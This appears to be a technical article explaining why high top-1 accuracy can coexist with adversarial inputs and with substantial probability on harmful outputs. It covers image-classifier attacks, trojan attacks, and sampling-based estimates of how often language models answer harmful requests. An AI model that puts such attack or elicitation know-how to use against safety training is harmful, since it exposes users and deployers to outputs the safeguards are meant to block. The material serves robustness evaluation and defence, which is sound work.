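# The gap between a neural network's top-1 accuracy and its probability of adversarial outputs

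## What top-1 accuracy leaves out

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each answer on a fixed list. The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the network's most probable answer is correct. The score depends only on which answer is most probable, so with three possible answers, a network counts as right whether it gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 or gives it 0.34 and the other two 0.33 each. The score also covers only the inputs in the test set, and a network can be right on all of them but wrong on copies with changes too small to see.

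Top-1 accuracy leaves two probabilities unmeasured, and both can be large even when top-1 accuracy is high. One is the probability that the network's top answer is wrong after a slight change to the input. The other is the total probability that the network assigns to wrong or harmful answers when the input is unchanged. The second matters most for language models, the networks behind chatbots, because they usually pick their words at random according to the probabilities they compute.

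### Scores, softmax and argmax

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number for each class. These scores, or logits, can have any size and either sign. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for input $x$, then

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

The exponential makes every term positive, so no class gets a probability of exactly zero, however absurd it is as an answer. The division makes the terms add up to 1. Softmax also keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit has the highest probability.

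Argmax returns the output with the highest score and ignores the others. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) gives an example with four classes whose probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, where argmax returns the second class. It would return the same class if the probabilities were 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01.

### Small changes to the input

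A perturbation is a change $\delta$ added to an input, and testers usually limit its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains one common limit by how computers store images. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if every pixel differs by less than that. The corresponding limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Other limits restrict the overall length of $\delta$. The inputs within a limit form a region around the original called a norm ball.

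An adversarial input is close to an input the network classifies correctly, but the network gives it a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

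### Language models as classifiers

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the network computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into a probability distribution over the next token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

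At each step, the network outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token (the argmax), adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The same prompt therefore always gives the same answer. That answer may not be the most probable one overall, because the most probable token at one step can lead to improbable continuations.

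Sampling instead picks each token at random, according to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into pieces whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. A leading token with probability 0.45 is therefore not chosen 55% of the time. If the leading token had that probability at ten steps in a row, sampling would follow the greedy path through all ten with probability $0.45^{10}$, or about once in 2,900 attempts. Testing the greedy answer thus examines only one of the many texts that users might see.

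A setting called temperature, $T$, adjusts the odds before the draw by dividing every logit by the same positive number:

$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}.$$

At temperature $T = 1$, the probabilities are unchanged. As $T$ falls towards zero, the top token gets nearly all the probability and sampling approaches greedy decoding. As $T$ grows, the tokens become closer to equally likely. The top token is the same at every temperature, so a score based on argmax does not change.

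### The formulas

Suppose a test set has $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k \, p(k \mid x_i) = y_i\big].$$

The other quantities depend on a set $B$ of adversarial outputs, which are outputs the tester decides beforehand are wrong or harmful for the given input. In ordinary classification, $B$ contains every label except the correct one. For a chatbot, it might contain every answer that gives working instructions for a crime.

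The adversarial share is the fraction of inputs in a stated region, under a stated distribution $D$, whose argmax output is adversarial:

$$S = \Pr_{x' \sim D}\big[\arg\max_k \, p(k \mid x') \in B\big].$$

The adversarial output mass is the total probability the network assigns to adversarial outputs for one fixed input:

$$M(x) = \sum_{k \in B} p(k \mid x).$$

The size of the winning margin has no effect in $S$, because the input is random and the argmax is kept. $M$ uses a fixed input and no argmax, so any probability on a bad answer counts.

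Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write the adversarial share in terms of logits. For an original image of class $c$, they compute

$$s(x') = \max_{k \neq c}\,\big[z_k(x') - z_c(x')\big],$$

the lead of the strongest rival class over $c$. The lead is negative while the prediction holds, and the share is the probability that $s(x') \ge 0$. Webb and colleagues take $c$ to be the network's own prediction on the original image. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use the true label instead, which comes to the same thing whenever the original prediction is correct. They also work with the complement, $1 - S$, under the name probabilistic robustness: the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction correct.

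For inputs that are strings of bits, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, count the inputs that have a given property and divide by the number of possible inputs. The result is a probability if every input is equally likely. Wu and Hilton (2024) apply the same idea to text in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They draw prompts from a formally specified distribution, still take the argmax as the output, and estimate how often the output has some rare property.

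For whole answers from a language model, the sum in $M(x)$ runs over token sequences. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines $M(x)$ as the probability that an answer sampled for a fixed query is labeled harmful by a judge, a second program that labels answers. The sum has too many terms to compute directly, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{94}$ possible answers of just 20 tokens, so testers must estimate $M(x)$ from samples.

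A third figure often appears next to top-1 accuracy. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under the strongest perturbation tried or allowed:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k \, p(k \mid x_i + \delta) = y_i\big].$$

Because of the minimum, a test input counts as a failure if its region contains even one adversarial input. Testers usually search for such an input with an algorithm called an attack. An attack can miss adversarial inputs, so accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

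### A three-class example

A network might output the probabilities (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) on every test input, where the first class is always correct. Its top-1 accuracy is 100%, because argmax always returns the first class. Its adversarial output mass is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45, so an answer sampled from it is wrong 45% of the time.

Changing the temperature changes the probability of sampling a wrong answer but not the top-1 accuracy. At $T = 0.5$ the probabilities become about (0.73, 0.22, 0.05), and a sampled answer is wrong 27% of the time. At $T = 2$ they become about (0.44, 0.33, 0.23), and it is wrong 56% of the time. The gap can be far wider with more classes, because the top answer among $K$ classes needs a probability only slightly above $1/K$. At $T = 1$, a network with perfect top-1 accuracy on a thousand classes could still put almost 99.9% of its probability on wrong answers.

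Now suppose each test input has 100 slightly altered copies, all equally likely. The network's output is unchanged on 97 of them. On the other three, it shifts to (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), so argmax selects the second class. The adversarial share is 3%. Top-1 accuracy is still 100%, because the altered copies are not in the test set. Worst-case accuracy is 0%, because the network misclassifies at least one copy of every test input.

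The table below lists this network as A. Network B is very confident, but its prediction flips on the same three copies. Network C has confidence as low as A's, but its prediction never flips.

| Network | Output on the test input | Output on the three copies | Top-1 accuracy | Adversarial share | Adversarial output mass | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | 100% | 3% | 45% | 0% |
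| B | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 100% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| C | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | 100% | 0% | 45% | 100% |

Top-1 accuracy doesn't determine the share or the mass, and neither of those determines the other. Early image classifiers behaved much like Network B. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixels of handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits easy for people to read. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The same kind of network misclassified about 1% of unaltered digits.

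### When inputs vary

The adversarial share matters when a system acts on the top answer and its inputs are noisy or varied. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training such a network to have no adversarial inputs is almost certainly infeasible, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. Knowing how often the network fails helps with that decision, because knowing only that it can fail is not enough. If the car always acts on the top label, the probability the network gives the other labels has no direct effect on what the car does.

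Adversarial share and worst-case accuracy can give very different impressions of the same network. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its top-1 accuracy was 94.85%. Among the images it classified correctly, uniform random noise of radius 0.03 left 97.64% of predictions correct, an average adversarial share of 2.36%. About 92.6% of all test images were therefore classified correctly both with and without the noise. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, accuracy on all test images was 0.0%. When the noise radius was increased to 0.12, the adversarial share rose to about 53%.

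Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast in 2013. Optimized changes of roughly 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise more than ten times as strong, even though that noise made the digits hardly readable.

### When outputs are sampled

The probability of adversarial outputs matters when a system samples its answers at random. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out that most evaluations of language models use greedy decoding, although most applications use sampling. If the greedy answer to a prompt is safe, a greedy evaluation records no risk for that prompt, however likely harmful answers are.

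Even a small probability of an adversarial answer adds up over repeated samples. If that probability is $M$, the chance of at least one adversarial answer in $n$ independent samples is $1 - (1 - M)^n$. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of $M = 0.01$ and $n = 16$, for which the chance is about 15%. Far smaller values of $M$ matter at the scale of a public chatbot. Angell and colleagues note that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average.

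They also measured how much greedy decoding misses by giving five language models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A single harmful answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count, so this does not mean that harmful answers were common. The judge may also have wrongly flagged some answers as harmful. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms at a rate common to both models cannot explain most of the 74.0%.

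A chatbot usually faces both kinds of variation at once, because people word the same request differently and the system samples its replies. The overall probability of an adversarial answer is the average of $M(x')$ over the distribution of inputs. For network A, with its 100 altered copies, this is 0.97 × 0.45 + 0.03 × 0.60, or about 45.5%. This average is close to the mass on the original input, but in real models the probability can vary much more between inputs. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

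## Why a network can be accurate and still give probability to adversarial outputs

If every answer except the correct one counts as adversarial, the adversarial output mass of an input $x$ is called the wrong mass and equals $M(x) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct answer. A low wrong mass guarantees high accuracy, but a highly accurate network can still have a high wrong mass.

### What accuracy implies about wrong mass

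Suppose argmax returns a wrong class. That class has at least as much probability as the correct one, and the two together cannot exceed 1. The correct class therefore has at most 1/2, and the wrong mass is at least 1/2. Averaging over the $N$ test inputs gives

$$\text{top-1 error} \;\le\; 2 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(x_i).$$

So a mean wrong mass of 1% guarantees a top-1 accuracy of at least 98%. No factor smaller than 2 would work, because a network can be wrong while giving the wrong answer a probability barely above 0.5, such as 0.51, and the right answer the rest.

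With $K$ classes, the correct answer can rank first with a probability just above $1/K$. A network with 100% accuracy can therefore give wrong answers an average total probability of almost $1 - 1/K$, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.999% for 100,000.

The factor of 2 holds only when the adversarial set $B$ includes every wrong answer. If $B$ contains just a few harmful answers, one of them can be the most likely answer with a probability barely above $1/K$, while harmless answers share the rest. The bound then weakens from 2 to $K$ times the mean mass.

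### Why the wrong mass never reaches zero

The range of the logits limits how small a class's softmax probability can be. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that if the highest and lowest of $K$ logits differ by $\Delta$, every class has a probability between $e^{-\Delta}/K$ and $e^{\Delta}/K$ at temperature 1. The paper is mainly about softmax inside a network, where it weights parts of the input, but the bound also holds in the output layer. With finite logits, then, no class has a probability of exactly zero, although a computer may round a tiny probability down to zero.

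The upper limit matters more for large vocabularies. If the top class leads each of the others by the same margin $m$, its probability is

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-m}}.$$

If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the top token's logit is 10 higher than each of the others, each other token has $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045, times the top token's probability. But the 99,999 others together have about 4.5 times the top token's probability, which leaves the top token with about 18%.

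| Number of classes | Top probability with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for a top probability of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.96% | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 18.1% | 16.1 |

Training widens the correct class's lead but never eliminates the wrong mass. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p(y \mid x)$ for each example. It reaches zero only if the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, which would take an infinite lead. Training lowers the loss by pushing the correct logit up and the wrong ones down. The strength of the upward push equals the remaining wrong mass, so the push weakens as training succeeds. Veličković and colleagues suggest this as one reason why trained networks keep their logits within a moderate range. Another is that extreme confidence produces a large loss on mislabeled training examples. Cross-entropy still limits the wrong mass $M$,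 since $-\log(1 - M)$ is never smaller than $M$. The mean wrong mass on a test set is therefore at most the mean loss on it.

Language models also spread probability because many different tokens can follow the same text. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that the loss goes to infinity as the probability a model gives to a token that occurs goes to zero. A model that cannot identify the impossible tokens therefore lowers its expected loss by giving every token a little probability. Hewitt and colleagues describe the resulting distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform one, which they acknowledge is an idealization. Even a model with a perfect fit would produce harmful text as often as such text occurs in the training data.

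Many systems cut off part of this tail before sampling. A common method, top-p, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and sets the probabilities of the others to zero. This can remove good tokens. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 large, an early language model from OpenAI, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with $p = 0.95$ removes every other continuation. Top-p can also keep a harmful token with a probability of 5% if the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it add up to less than $p$. For a system that truncates, testers need to compute $M(x)$ from the truncated probabilities.

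### Small chances per token add up

Suppose a sampled answer has a 0.1% chance of taking a bad turn at each token, such as starting to comply with a harmful request. Over 500 tokens, the chance of at least one bad turn is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

The good token could have a probability of 99.9% at every step, so greedy decoding would never choose a bad one. But to keep the total chance of sampling a bad token below 1% over a 500-token output, the chance per token would have to be below about 1 in 50,000.

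The calculation holds as long as the chance of a bad turn is 0.1% at each step, given that none has happened yet, even if the steps are not independent. In practice the risk varies from token to token, and if most of it falls on the first few tokens, a longer answer adds little risk.

The model may also recover from a bad turn, so a bad turn doesn't always ruin the answer. Hewitt and colleagues show a case where the model doesn't recover. They took a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four and mixed in a small uniform probability for every word. The text made sense until the sampler picked a word to which the original model had given zero probability. The text then became gibberish, because the new context wasn't in the model's training data. Neural networks handle unfamiliar contexts better, so for them the 39% chance of a bad turn is only an upper limit on the chance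 of a ruined answer.

### Classes that never win

A class can have substantial probability without being the top answer for any input. Grivas and colleagues call such classes unargmaxable. The last layer of a language model computes each logit as $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is a list of features of the text so far, $w_k$ is a list of weights for token $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. A translation model might have 30,000 tokens but only about 1,000 features. With so few dimensions, one token's weights can be a weighted average of other tokens' weights. If the constants are zero, that token's logit is the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits, so it can't be larger than the largest of them.

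For example, suppose the fourth class's logit is always the average of the other three. If those are 0.5, −0.25 and −0.25, the fourth is 0, and the probabilities are about 39%, 19%, 19% and 24%. Sampling returns the fourth class about a quarter of the time. Argmax does not return it for any input, except perhaps in an exact tie, so no test based on argmax would find it.

Grivas and colleagues tested 7 language models and 143 translation models for unargmaxable tokens, which no features can make the most probable output. For each token, they searched for features that would give it the highest probability, using an exact method whenever a quick search failed. Only 13 models had unargmaxable tokens. All 13 were translation models, and the tokens were mostly rare and noisy vocabulary entries.

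### Chosen and random changes to the input

A network can also be accurate on its test set and have adversarial inputs close to every test image. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is enough to cause these inputs, which earlier researchers had attributed to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each of the $d$ pixel values by a weight and adding the results. If an attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction its weight favors, the score changes by $\epsilon m d$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes only slightly.

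Random changes mostly cancel out. If the weights have similar sizes and the signs of the shifts are random, the score typically changes by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{d}$. Goodfellow and colleagues used this cancellation to explain why noise is a poor defense. Their network had an error rate of 89.4% on attacked digits. Training with random noise left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on attacked digits (adversarial training) reduced it to 17.9%.

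The adversarial share of a linear classifier follows from some geometry. Its decision boundary, where the answer changes, is the flat surface $w \cdot x + b = 0$. An input $x$ lies at distance

$$r = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

from it. A perturbation of length $r$ aimed straight at the boundary reaches it, and any further step flips the answer. For a perturbation of length $R$ in a random direction, only the part that points towards the boundary matters. The squares of the $d$ components add up to $R^2$, and no direction is special, so each square averages $R^2/d$. The part pointing towards the boundary therefore has a typical size of $R/\sqrt{d}$, and for large $d$ it closely follows a normal distribution. The adversarial share is

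$$S \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r\sqrt{d}}{R}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sqrt{d} \approx 55$. If random perturbations are ten times as long as the shortest successful attack, the share is $\Phi(-5.54)$, or about 1.5 in 100 million. The share is about 1% at 24 times the length and about 16% at 55 times.

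An attacker can benefit from this geometry even with limited control over the input. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that if an attacker can only combine $m$ randomly chosen directions, the shortest successful perturbation for a linear classifier is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times $r$. With 1% of the directions, it is only about ten times as long as with all of them.

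### A theorem on accurate classifiers that withstand noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that a classifier can be accurate, withstand random noise and still be open to small attacks on almost every input. Their first theorem covers one input at distance $r$ from a flat boundary. If a random perturbation is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius $R \ge r$, it flips the answer with probability at most

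$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For $d = 3{,}072$ and $R = 10r$, the limit is about 1 in 10 million, which is looser than the estimate above but guaranteed.

They then add a distribution of inputs. Each of two classes lies inside a ball of radius 1, and the centers of the balls are $2r$ apart. The classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary halfway between the centers. The density of each class is at most $A$ times that of a uniform distribution over its ball. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to any flat surface through its center, so most inputs are about $r$ from the boundary, on the correct side. The table gives the resulting limits, with values for $d = 3{,}072$, $r = 0.1$ and uniform classes ($A = 1$).

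| Event | Upper limit on its probability | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier gets a random input wrong | $\frac{1}{2}A(1-r^2)^{d/2}$ | 1 in 10 million |
| No attack of length up to $a$ makes it get the input wrong | $\frac{1}{2}A(1-(a-r)^2)^{d/2}$ | 1 in 10 million, for $a = 0.2$ |
| It gets the input wrong after a random perturbation of length up to $R$ | $A\big(1-(\tfrac{r}{1+R})^2\big)^{d/2}$ | 2 in 100,000 for $R = 0.2$; 2% for $R = 1$ |

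Sutton and colleagues also prove that in this setting the gradient of the loss, which attackers can compute easily, points directly toward the boundary. An attack that works on one input by some margin also works on most other inputs of the same class.

Real images fit the limit on density badly because they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. This makes $A$ so large that the limits in the table are of little use. The first theorem avoids this problem because it concerns a single input. A more general version allows any distribution and a boundary with limited bends, but its limits are useful only if the bends are small compared with typical inputs' distances from the boundary. The results also concern perturbations of fixed total length. If testers instead fix the maximum change per pixel, the total length grows with $\sqrt{d}$, and the share need not shrink as images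 get larger.

Trained networks show the same pattern. Sutton and colleagues trained small image networks to distinguish pairs of classes, found the shortest successful attack along the gradient for each image, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations at multiples of that length. For CIFAR-10, median test accuracy was 95.8%, and gradient attacks succeeded on 90.0% of images. At least one of the 2,000 random perturbations succeeded on 0.17% of those images at up to twice the attack's length, 2.6% at up to five times and 40.6% at up to ten times.

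The 40.6% includes every image with at least one success in 2,000, so it is not an adversarial share. A share of 1 in 4,000 on every image would produce about the same figure, but even that is far above the 1.5 in 100 million that the linear formula gives for ten times the distance. Part of the excess probably comes from the attack, which searched in only one direction per image and so may have missed a closer part of the boundary. If the true distance were 1.6 times shorter than the attack's estimate, the formula would give 1 in 4,000. Curvature could also contribute, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

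The success rate at ten times the attack's length was much lower on ImageNet, whose larger photographs have 150,528 values each. It was 2.5% for one standard network and 1.4% for another. The theory predicts that the rate falls as the number of values per image grows, although these networks also differed from the CIFAR-10 ones in design and task.

### What carries over to trained networks

Fawzi and colleagues showed that the relation between noise and distance also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They measured the shortest successful perturbation within random sets of directions for four image networks. Its length was within 10% of the $\sqrt{d/m}$ prediction on average, even when the attack could use only 1% of the directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extended the $\sqrt{d}$ relation to other kinds of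 noise for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, and found that the predictions also fit deep networks.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested whether the linear formula can predict the distance to the boundary from the error rate under noise. They added Gaussian noise, which changes each value independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ and has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The formula then becomes $r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(S)$, where $r$ is the distance and $S$ is the error rate. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about 5.54, and a 1% error rate under that noise predicts an error at distance 0.23. For several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the closest error that an attack found was near the predicted distance for most images. A network with adversarial training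 deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

The prediction can still miss the nearest wrong class. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of copies with added noise of $\sigma = 0.08$ as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error with that label at distance 0.246, and an attack targeting the label found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

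Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that if a share $S$ below one half of noisy copies fail, at least half of all noisy copies lie within a distance $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(S)$ of an error. This holds for any network, however curved its boundary. A measurable adversarial share therefore implies that typical noisy images are close to errors. The converse is false, because a network can have an error next to every image while the errors fill almost none of the space.

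Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the nearest point on the boundary, then repeated the search at right angles to the directions already found, for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, and the boundary was usually close in the directions between these too. Adversarial inputs therefore occupy broad regions rather than thin spikes. In ordinary networks, the boundary curved much more along the directions that attacks found than along random ones. The flat approximation therefore breaks down along attack directions, which may help explain why it still works for random noise.

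Adversarial training can make the boundaries flatter even though Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network fit the linear prediction worst, because the two measurements concern different scales. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature at points on the boundary, whereas the linear prediction depends on the boundary's shape out to the much greater distances that random noise reaches.

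Linearity alone does not explain why networks place their boundaries so close to images. A widely discussed proposal from 2019 is that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes to the image can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that this theory does not directly address adversarial inputs that work without adding or removing such features.

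Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of images that a network gives a chosen label with probability above 0.9. To find such images, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the probability passed that threshold. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. If a set extends in nearly every direction, most images are probably close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attacks better. The figure of 3,060 may partly reflect the random starting images, which vary in every dimension. A set can also extend in every direction yet fill a tiny fraction of the space, so a high dimension does not imply that a large share of images are adversarial.

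The average share can be much larger than the share the formula gives for a typical image, because a few images close to the boundary can account for most of the average. If 4% of images lie almost on the boundary, random noise changes the network's prediction on each of them about half the time, so the average share is about 2% even if noise never changes the prediction on the other images. The average of 2.36% that *PRBench* found for its CIFAR-10 network is therefore compatible with far smaller shares on most images.

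### Low-resolution binary inputs

Exact counts of adversarial inputs usually use small black-and-white images, where the linear formula can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. For example, a classifier might compare a 10 × 10 pixel image with a stored pattern and answer "match" if at least half of the pixels agree. If 53 agree and 47 differ, an attacker can change the answer by flipping four of the agreeing pixels. If noise instead flips ten pixels at random, the answer changes when at least seven of them were agreeing ones, which happens 21% of the time.

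Flipping $k$ pixels between 0 and 1 is a perturbation of length $\sqrt{k}$, so the attack has length 2 and the noise about 3.16. The classifier is linear, and its boundary is only 0.3 away. The attack has to be longer than that because the shortest route to the boundary shifts all 100 pixels by 0.03 each, and these pixels can only be 0 or 1. With $d = 100$, the noise length as $R$, and $r = 0.3$, the formula gives 17%, close to the true 21%. Using the attack's length as $r$ would wrongly give about 1 in 8 billion.

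With binary pixels, an attacker can no longer spread a change thinly over the whole image, which was the attacker's main advantage. The shortest valid attack becomes much longer, while random noise is as effective as before. The adversarial share can therefore be large even though every adversarial input is several pixel flips away.

Low resolution also raises the share directly by reducing $d$. When the noise is ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the formula gives a share of 16% for inputs with 100 values and 1.5 in 100 million for inputs with 3,072 values.

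The probability of adversarial outputs also depends on the gap between classes. Sutton and colleagues prove that when two classes touch, the probability that random noise flips an answer does not fall to zero as the dimension grows. In their example, each class fills half a ball and the flat sides meet at the boundary, so typical inputs get closer to the boundary as dimensions are added. Similarly, shrinking images and rounding every pixel to black or white can leave images from different classes only a few pixel flips apart. In small binarized networks, whose weights and neuron values each take only two values, the share of adversarial outputs can therefore be large enough to count exactly.

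## Stating exactly which probability is to be measured

Two testers can get very different adversarial shares for the same network without either making a mistake, because the share depends on five choices. Each tester must decide which outputs count as adversarial (the event), which inputs to consider (the region), how likely each of those inputs is (the distribution), how the system turns its probabilities into an output (the decoding rule), and whether to include inputs that the network misclassifies before any change.

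### The event

Suppose a network labels 1,000 altered copies of an image of a 3, calling 970 of them "3", 20 "8", 6 "5" and 4 "9". The adversarial share is 3% if any wrong label counts, but 0.4% if only "9" counts. Baluta and colleagues count both kinds of event. To measure robustness, they count images that get any label other than the original one. They also study trojan attacks, in which an attacker trains a network to give a chosen label to any image with a certain pattern. For these attacks, they count only the images with the pattern that get the chosen label.

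For a language model, the event is usually a set of harmful answers, and the tester needs a rule for deciding which answers count as harmful. The judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. If 5 answers in 10,000 score at least 0.75 and another 20 score 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the measured probability from 0.05% to 0.25%.

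### The region and the distribution

If a region allows at most two flipped pixels in a black-and-white image of 100 pixels, it contains 5,051 images, made up of the original, 100 images with one flip and 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 with two. A uniform distribution makes all of these images equally likely. Because 98% of them have exactly two flips, a probability measured under this distribution mostly describes the edge of the region.

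Suppose the network classifies the original correctly but gets 4 of the one-flip images (4%) and 600 of the two-flip images (12%) wrong. The adversarial share then depends heavily on the distribution:

| Distribution within the region | Chance of exactly two flips | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,051 images are equally likely | 98% | 12.0% |
| Zero, one and two flips are equally likely | 33% | 5.4% |
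| Each pixel flips independently with probability 0.5% (results with more than two flips left out) | 8% | 2.2% |

The share of adversarial inputs also changes when the region is larger. In one of the binarized networks that Baluta and colleagues tested, it averaged 11.1% for at most two flips and 22.3% for exactly five.

Real-valued images have the same concentration at the edge. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and in a ball with that many dimensions, all but about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the volume lies in the outer 1% of the radius.

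A deployed system may receive inputs in very different proportions from these. A good camera may rarely flip a pixel, but a moving one blurs many neighboring pixels together. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested a ResNet-18 on images of colorectal tissue. Its top-1 accuracy was 90.68%, but its probabilistic robustness was 40.20% under motion blur and between 63% and 77% under changes in brightness. Testing the network with only one of these perturbations would be a poor guide to how it handles the other.

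### Weighted counting

Ordinary model counting gives every input the same weight, whereas weighted counting gives each pixel its own probability of being white or black. The weight of an image is the product of its pixels' probabilities, and the total weight of the adversarial images is the probability of drawing one.

Dudek, Fried and Meel (2020) turn this problem back into ordinary counting in *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality*. If a pixel is white with probability 2/3, they add a variable to the formula so that a white pixel has two versions and a black pixel has one. An image with $a$ white pixels then appears $2^a$ times in the count. For 100 such pixels, dividing the count by $3^{100}$ gives the probability.

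An earlier method could only use fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so with two extra variables per pixel it had to round 2/3 to 3/4. The errors multiply across pixels. For an all-zero input of 66 bits, the rounding makes the weight too small by a factor of $(4/3)^{66}$, or about 176 million.

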